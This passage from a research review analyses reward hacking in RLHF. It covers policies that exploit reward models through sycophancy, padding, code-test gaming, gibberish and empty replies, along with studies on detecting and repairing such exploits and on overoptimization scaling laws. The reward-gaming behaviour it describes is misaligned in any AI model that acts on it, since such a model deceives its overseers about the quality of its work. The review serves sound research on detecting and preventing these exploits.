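minus a KL penalty, so it gains most from responses that score highly and escape detection. In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the product $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ set to 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code.

In a test on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the reward model's scores did not separate the two groups, averaging 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The auditor gave the genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4%. The reward model's internal state therefore contains information about exploits that its score does not reflect. The reward model may not make the distinction itself, though, because the auditor is a separate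 network with at least 25 million parameters and may compute much of it.

Testing each auditor on the other settings gives some evidence on whether the exploits share a flaw. Each score is the probability that an auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, so 0.5 is chance. Auditors scored 0.79 to 0.84 in their own settings, 0.75 to 0.77 when moved between sycophancy and length, and 0.55 to 0.62 when moved to or from code. Padding and agreement thus seem to leave a similar trace in the reward model, while code gaming leaves a mostly different one.

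The hacker's own behavior also spread between settings. Training it on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. Beigi and colleagues conclude that reward hacking generalizes across domains, but these results are evidence about the policy more than the reward model. During training on code, the reward model scored only answers to coding tasks, so the increase in sycophancy must have come from how the policy's weights generalized. This could happen whether the reward model had one flaw or many. A useful control would be to reward correct code for the same number of steps and check whether sycophancy still rises.

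These results do not show whether gibberish would leave the same trace as mild exploits such as flattery, because the hacking policy was trained with a KL penalty meant to keep its responses close to plausible language.

### One direction or several

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, looked for exploits in the same internal state. They first built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one, covering 13 patterns of exploit, including fake authority, broken reasoning, agreement with the user, off-topic answers and polished writing that hides mistakes. For 784 pairs, lawyers prepared good answers to legal and policy questions, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer with a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flawed versions were only 1% longer on average, so length could hardly explain a high score.

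Eight reward models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, ranked between 68% and 84% of the test pairs correctly. Some weaknesses affected only certain models. When the flawed answer had its caveats removed, one 3-billion-parameter model ranked only 21% of pairs correctly, while the 20-billion-parameter model ranked 77% correctly. Other weaknesses were common to all eight. No model ranked more than 79% of pairs correctly on one of the two patterns of broken reasoning, although six ranked every pair correctly on the other. Because a language model wrote most of the flawed answers, the benchmark shows which exploits would work but can't show which ones a policy would find.

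The researchers' repair uses the fact that the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, $R = w^\top h$, where $h$ is the internal state and $w$ is a list of weights. For each reward model, they chose the three or four professional patterns it handled worst. For each pattern, they took the training pairs that fooled the model and averaged the change in $h$ from the good response to the flawed one. This gives one direction per pattern. They then removed some of the weight along these directions:

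$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of $w$ in the space spanned by the directions. Suppose $w = (3, 4)$ and the exploit moves $h$ two units along the first axis. Before the edit, the exploit gains 6 points. With $\alpha = 1$, the first weight becomes zero and the exploit gains nothing. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the weight becomes −0.75 and the exploit loses 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues chose a value of $\alpha$ above 1 for all eight reward models, so the edited models penalize these directions instead of ignoring them.

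The edit raised accuracy on the chosen patterns by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for the better of two fine-tuning methods. On the remaining patterns, the average gain was only about one point. The paper reports that all eight models improved on the remaining patterns, but its results show small declines for three. This is fairly good evidence that the exploits come from many flaws, because if they all came from one, repairing the worst few should have helped far more with the rest.

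Liu and colleagues also argue that exploits occupy several dimensions inside the reward model, but their method partly guarantees this result. It computes each pattern's average from about 20 training pairs, or fewer after dropping those that did not fool the model. Three or four averages from such small samples will almost never line up exactly in a space with thousands of dimensions, even if they all reflect the same flaw. Testing whether removing a single shared direction works nearly as well as removing three or four would be more informative.

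They next estimated a style direction from the difference between long and short good answers and split each exploit direction into a style part and a remainder. Removing the style direction lowered accuracy on the chosen patterns by 0.8 points on average, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points. They conclude that the parts interact. But simple addition could produce the same result, because a ranking changes only when the total difference in score changes sign. Suppose style adds 1 to a flawed answer's score relative to the good answer's, a specific flaw adds another 1, and everything else subtracts 0.5. Removing either gain leaves the flawed answer ahead by 0.5, while removing both puts the good answer ahead. Still, the result counts against the idea that these exploits are only a matter of polished style.

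This kind of edit could test whether attacks and ordinary exploits share a flaw. Researchers would estimate one direction from gibberish that fools a reward model and another from the padded or flattering answers of a policy trained against the same model. They would remove each direction separately and measure both kinds of exploit. If removing the gibberish direction also lowered the scores of padded answers, the two kinds of exploit would probably have a common cause. Liu and colleagues did not train any policies on their edited reward models, so it is also unknown whether the repair would last during training.

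A single trait, such as length, may involve several features of a reward. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a reward function by comparing a policy's responses before and after RLHF, then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits internal states into simpler features. It flagged 22 features in the length setting, in four families: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. It flagged 19 features in three families in a setting where policies refused harmless requests. The exact counts mean little, because they depend partly on how many features the autoencoder can learn, and the features belong to the reconstructed reward, not the original reward model. But a defense that only counts words would miss a policy that kept its answers short and filled them with unnecessary caveats.

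## Whether exploits stay mild as optimization continues

Some of the best evidence for mild exploits comes from short runs. Bukharin and colleagues stopped their over-trained policies after 150 or 240 steps, when most responses were still decent. With ten times as many steps, the same policies might have only padded their answers further, or they might have started producing the broken text that deliberate attacks find.

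### The rise and fall of gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how gold reward changes over a long stretch of optimization. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to provide the gold reward. They used this model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling.

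They measured progress by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the average gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting policy has a gold reward of 0. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects the early gain, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly further optimization erodes it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty, and both coefficients differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

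Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With illustrative coefficients of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$, best-of-n sampling peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, with a gain of 0.6 standard deviations of gold reward. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak takes about 147 samples per prompt. The gain disappears at 16 nats, which would take 24 million samples per prompt.

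With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 0.74 above its starting value, when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$ (a KL divergence of about 55 nats). It returns to its starting value at about 400 nats and is 1.2 below it at 900 nats. The number of samples needed limits how far best-of-n can go in practice, but a policy can keep drifting as long as training continues.

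Larger reward models withstood optimization better. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with size, and $\beta$ again fell. In the second formula, even a small drop in $\beta$ has a large effect. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.08 in the example moves the peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises it from 0.74 to 1.25. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

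Policy size had less effect on when and how heavily policies exploited the reward model than might be expected if larger policies were more capable attackers. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. These are only two sizes, and both are small by current standards.

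A KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Stronger penalties only made runs stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why the curve does not identify the exploit

Gold reward curves average over many responses, so very different failures can produce the same curve. Suppose gold reward has fallen by 0.3 from its peak. Every response may have become 0.3 worse because of extra padding, or 3% of responses may have turned into gibberish that scores 10 points lower. The average would fall smoothly in the second case too if the share of gibberish grew gradually.

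One prompt in the paper shows how much detail is lost in the average. The prompt is a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, and the proxy is a small reward model with 12 million parameters.

| Samples per prompt | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
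| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score jumps up and down in this example, although the average over many prompts changes smoothly. All the later answers are fluent English rather than gibberish, but it's hard to think of a human preference that would favor a tornado over a sponge. The gold judge also scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, which suggests that its scores are sometimes wrong too.

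Gao and colleagues discuss several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the simplest, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid R = r] = r\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. Noise of this kind slows improvement but never reverses it, so it can't explain why gold reward falls.

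Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses that lie outside the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better within the training data, and the reward model wrongly extends this rule to answers that are already too long. Padding alone could produce the whole fall. Gibberish also lies outside the training data, so this explanation fits both kinds of exploit. They use "adversarial" only for policies that actively manipulate their reward models, which they did not think their own models could do. An adversarial input in the ordinary sense requires no such intention.

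The curves also leave out exploits of human taste, an omission that Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Because the gold judge supplied the training labels, $H - G$ was zero by construction. If the gold judge had learned from InstructGPT's labelers to overrate confident answers, exploiting this would have raised a policy's gold reward. A policy trained with real raters could become steadily more flattering or misleading while a curve of this kind showed only improvement.

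To learn whether the exploits themselves change, researchers would have to take responses from several points along a curve and have people sort them by the reader and rater tests. OpenAI's over-optimized Reddit summaries come from a single point, at 250 nats.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

If a KL penalty mostly works by stopping optimization early, its value depends on whether policies close to the reference are safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that they can be unsafe when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. A policy can then raise its average reward by any amount while staying arbitrarily close to the reference.

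The policy does this by making extremely high scores slightly less rare. If the reference policy exceeds a threshold with probability $q$, and the new policy raises this probability to $p$ without changing anything else, the KL divergence is

$$p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

In the following example, ordinary responses have an average reward of zero and $p = 10/t$, where $t$ is the threshold, so the average reward rises by at least about 10 points in every row. The heavy tail has $q = 1/t^3$, and the exponential tail, which counts as light, has $q = e^{-t}$.

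| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the exponential tail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, rarer and more extreme exploits require less KL divergence from the reference policy. In the last row, 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are what the reference policy would have written. If the extreme scores are all error, average quality does not improve, even though the average reward has risen by 10 points. A person who read a few hundred responses would almost certainly miss the exploit, even if it were severe.

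The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In the last row, the reference policy exceeds the threshold about once in $10^{18}$ responses, which is far too rare for a policy trained on its own samples to learn from. The paper suggests that ordinary training under a fixed penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence.

To see whether real reward models' scores have heavy tails, the researchers tested two open models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which would make them light-tailed. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

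Random samples reveal little about the most extreme scores, so the researchers also ran a gradient-guided token search against the larger reward model. The best input scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. Its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340 nats, an average of about −10 for each of its 133 tokens. A policy that wrote this input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from the chat model of about 13 nats and gain only 0.019 points of reward (the paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its other figures). Best-of-n sampling at the same KL divergence would gain far more.

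A better search might have found much higher scores. Zhang and colleagues later found gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers by 26 points on a different reward model. But high scores make a reward heavy-tailed only if the reference policy is fairly likely to produce them. At the earlier rough estimate of 20,000 nats, each point of that lead would still require more than 700 nats. A reward model can therefore contain severe errors that a policy can't exploit at low KL divergence.

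Light-tailed errors don't guarantee good results either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that quality keeps improving as the KL penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. The result can fail without independence. In one counterexample, the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, and those errors vary more widely than quality does. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses that the reward model overrates.

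The gold-reward curves of Gao and colleagues fall, even though the open reward models that have been tested seem to have light tails. The most likely explanation, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, is that a reward model's error depends on the quality of the response, so whatever raises the error also tends to make the response worse. Padding and gibberish would both fit this explanation. The paper also says that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

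### Bad behavior at a small distance

Cohen and colleagues identify a different weakness in the reference policy, which is usually trained to predict what people write. In an unfamiliar situation, it can't rule out things those people would never do, so it gives them some probability. Reinforcement learning can then amplify those that earn a high reward.

Simple behaviors are especially easy to amplify. In the idealized predictor that they analyze, each extra bit needed to describe a behavior halves its probability. Switching to a behavior that takes 20 bits to describe would therefore add at most $20 \log 2$, or about 14 nats, to the policy's KL divergence from the predictor. This increase occurs only once, however long the behavior lasts. More training data makes unfamiliar situations harder to describe, which raises the divergence, but so slowly that it helps very little.

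In their experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and a policy built on the same model played the teacher. The policy's reward was a small classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to restrain the policy or so strong that the policy learned nothing. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy had gained much less reward.

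The teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and short turns leave room for more replies. With 20 nats, the policy used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. Once silence was the pattern of the conversation, Mixtral itself predicted more of it, so the policy could stay silent using almost none of its remaining budget. With 10 nats, the policy also used nearly its whole budget on starting the silence, but it fell silent less reliably.

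GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. A policy that can diverge from its reference by 10 nats can always do what the reference does in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep answering with silence in even that share of real conversations. If they are right, the policy diverged more from human behavior than from the reference model's imitation of it.

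A small average divergence per token is also misleading. Twenty nats spread over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token, which seems negligible. But when the researchers made conversations longer without raising the total budget, empty turns stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. Once the policy had used the divergence needed to switch to empty turns, a longer conversation gave it more time to benefit from the switch.

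"Neutral" is a reasonable sentiment score for an empty reply, so the exploit was not an adversarial input. The mistake was to reward neutral replies at all and to add up the rewards over a conversation. The exploit is closer to the empty solutions that exploited the Qwen process reward model than to the gibberish reported by Zhang and colleagues. The run confirms only part of the theory, because the proof relies on the best strategies for earning reward being simple to describe, and that is not why the policy chose silence. Still, the run shows that a policy can fail badly at a KL divergence of 10 nats, while OpenAI's Reddit summaries followed the gist of each post at 250. KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to how severe an exploit is.

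As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It would give each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the trusted people assigns, so any one model could rule an action out. When too few actions remained, the policy would request human help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy for a large language model.

### Frozen and refreshed reward models

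The strongest direct evidence about freezing reward models comes from video games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The reward model learned from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds and kept training on new comparisons of the agent's latest play. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the true score, instead of a person.

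The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Even with a reward model that was already trained, the new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward models were still being updated, and they did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The reward model's scores kept rising while the game score collapsed. Agents with updated reward models also exploited errors at times, but Ibarz and colleagues saw the problem persist only when the reward model was frozen.

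Each frozen reward model had already guided one agent to a good result. Its errors did little harm as long as fresh comparisons covered that agent's behavior, but a new agent could reach errors that nobody was correcting. This fits the critics' argument that a reward model only has to be right about what the current policy does. It also shows that a successful run is weak evidence that the reward model is safe for the next policy. Several new agents found exploits even though they could reach them only by playing.

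However, the new agent differed from the original in more than its feedback, because it also started from scratch with a finished reward model. Letting the original agent continue on the frozen reward model would have isolated the effect of stopping the comparisons. The drop was large in only three of the nine games.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much refreshing should help when training language models. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, its gold reward would be

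$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

In the earlier example, a single run to $d = 20.1$ loses its whole gain. Four rounds, each covering a distance of about 5, would end with a gain of 2.8, nearly four times the peak of the single run. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. According to the paper, the formula should break down when rounds become very short.

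*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested refreshing the reward model, using a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. Each round used 1,000 new comparisons and 6,000 steps of policy training. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence.

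Keeping all earlier comparisons may help partly because it provides more data. The version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, is a better test of freshness. It also improved greatly, so comparisons of the current policy's responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original model's responses. The researchers ran this version only four times, compared with eight for the others.

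The study also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the gap between the two grew again once the policy had moved far enough, and it grew fastest in the first round.

A new reward model did not reliably repair a policy that had already overoptimized. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Averaging the old and new weights between rounds helped in most cases but did not fix the worst runs.

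These runs are relevant to the disagreement about whether a short period of exploitation does lasting harm. The harm did last, but the study attributes it to a loss of variety, not to the hidden habits that worry FAR AI's side. When a policy writes nearly the same thing every time, training has few better responses to reinforce, even with an accurate reward model. Restarting from the original model avoids the problem but discards anything useful the policy had learned.
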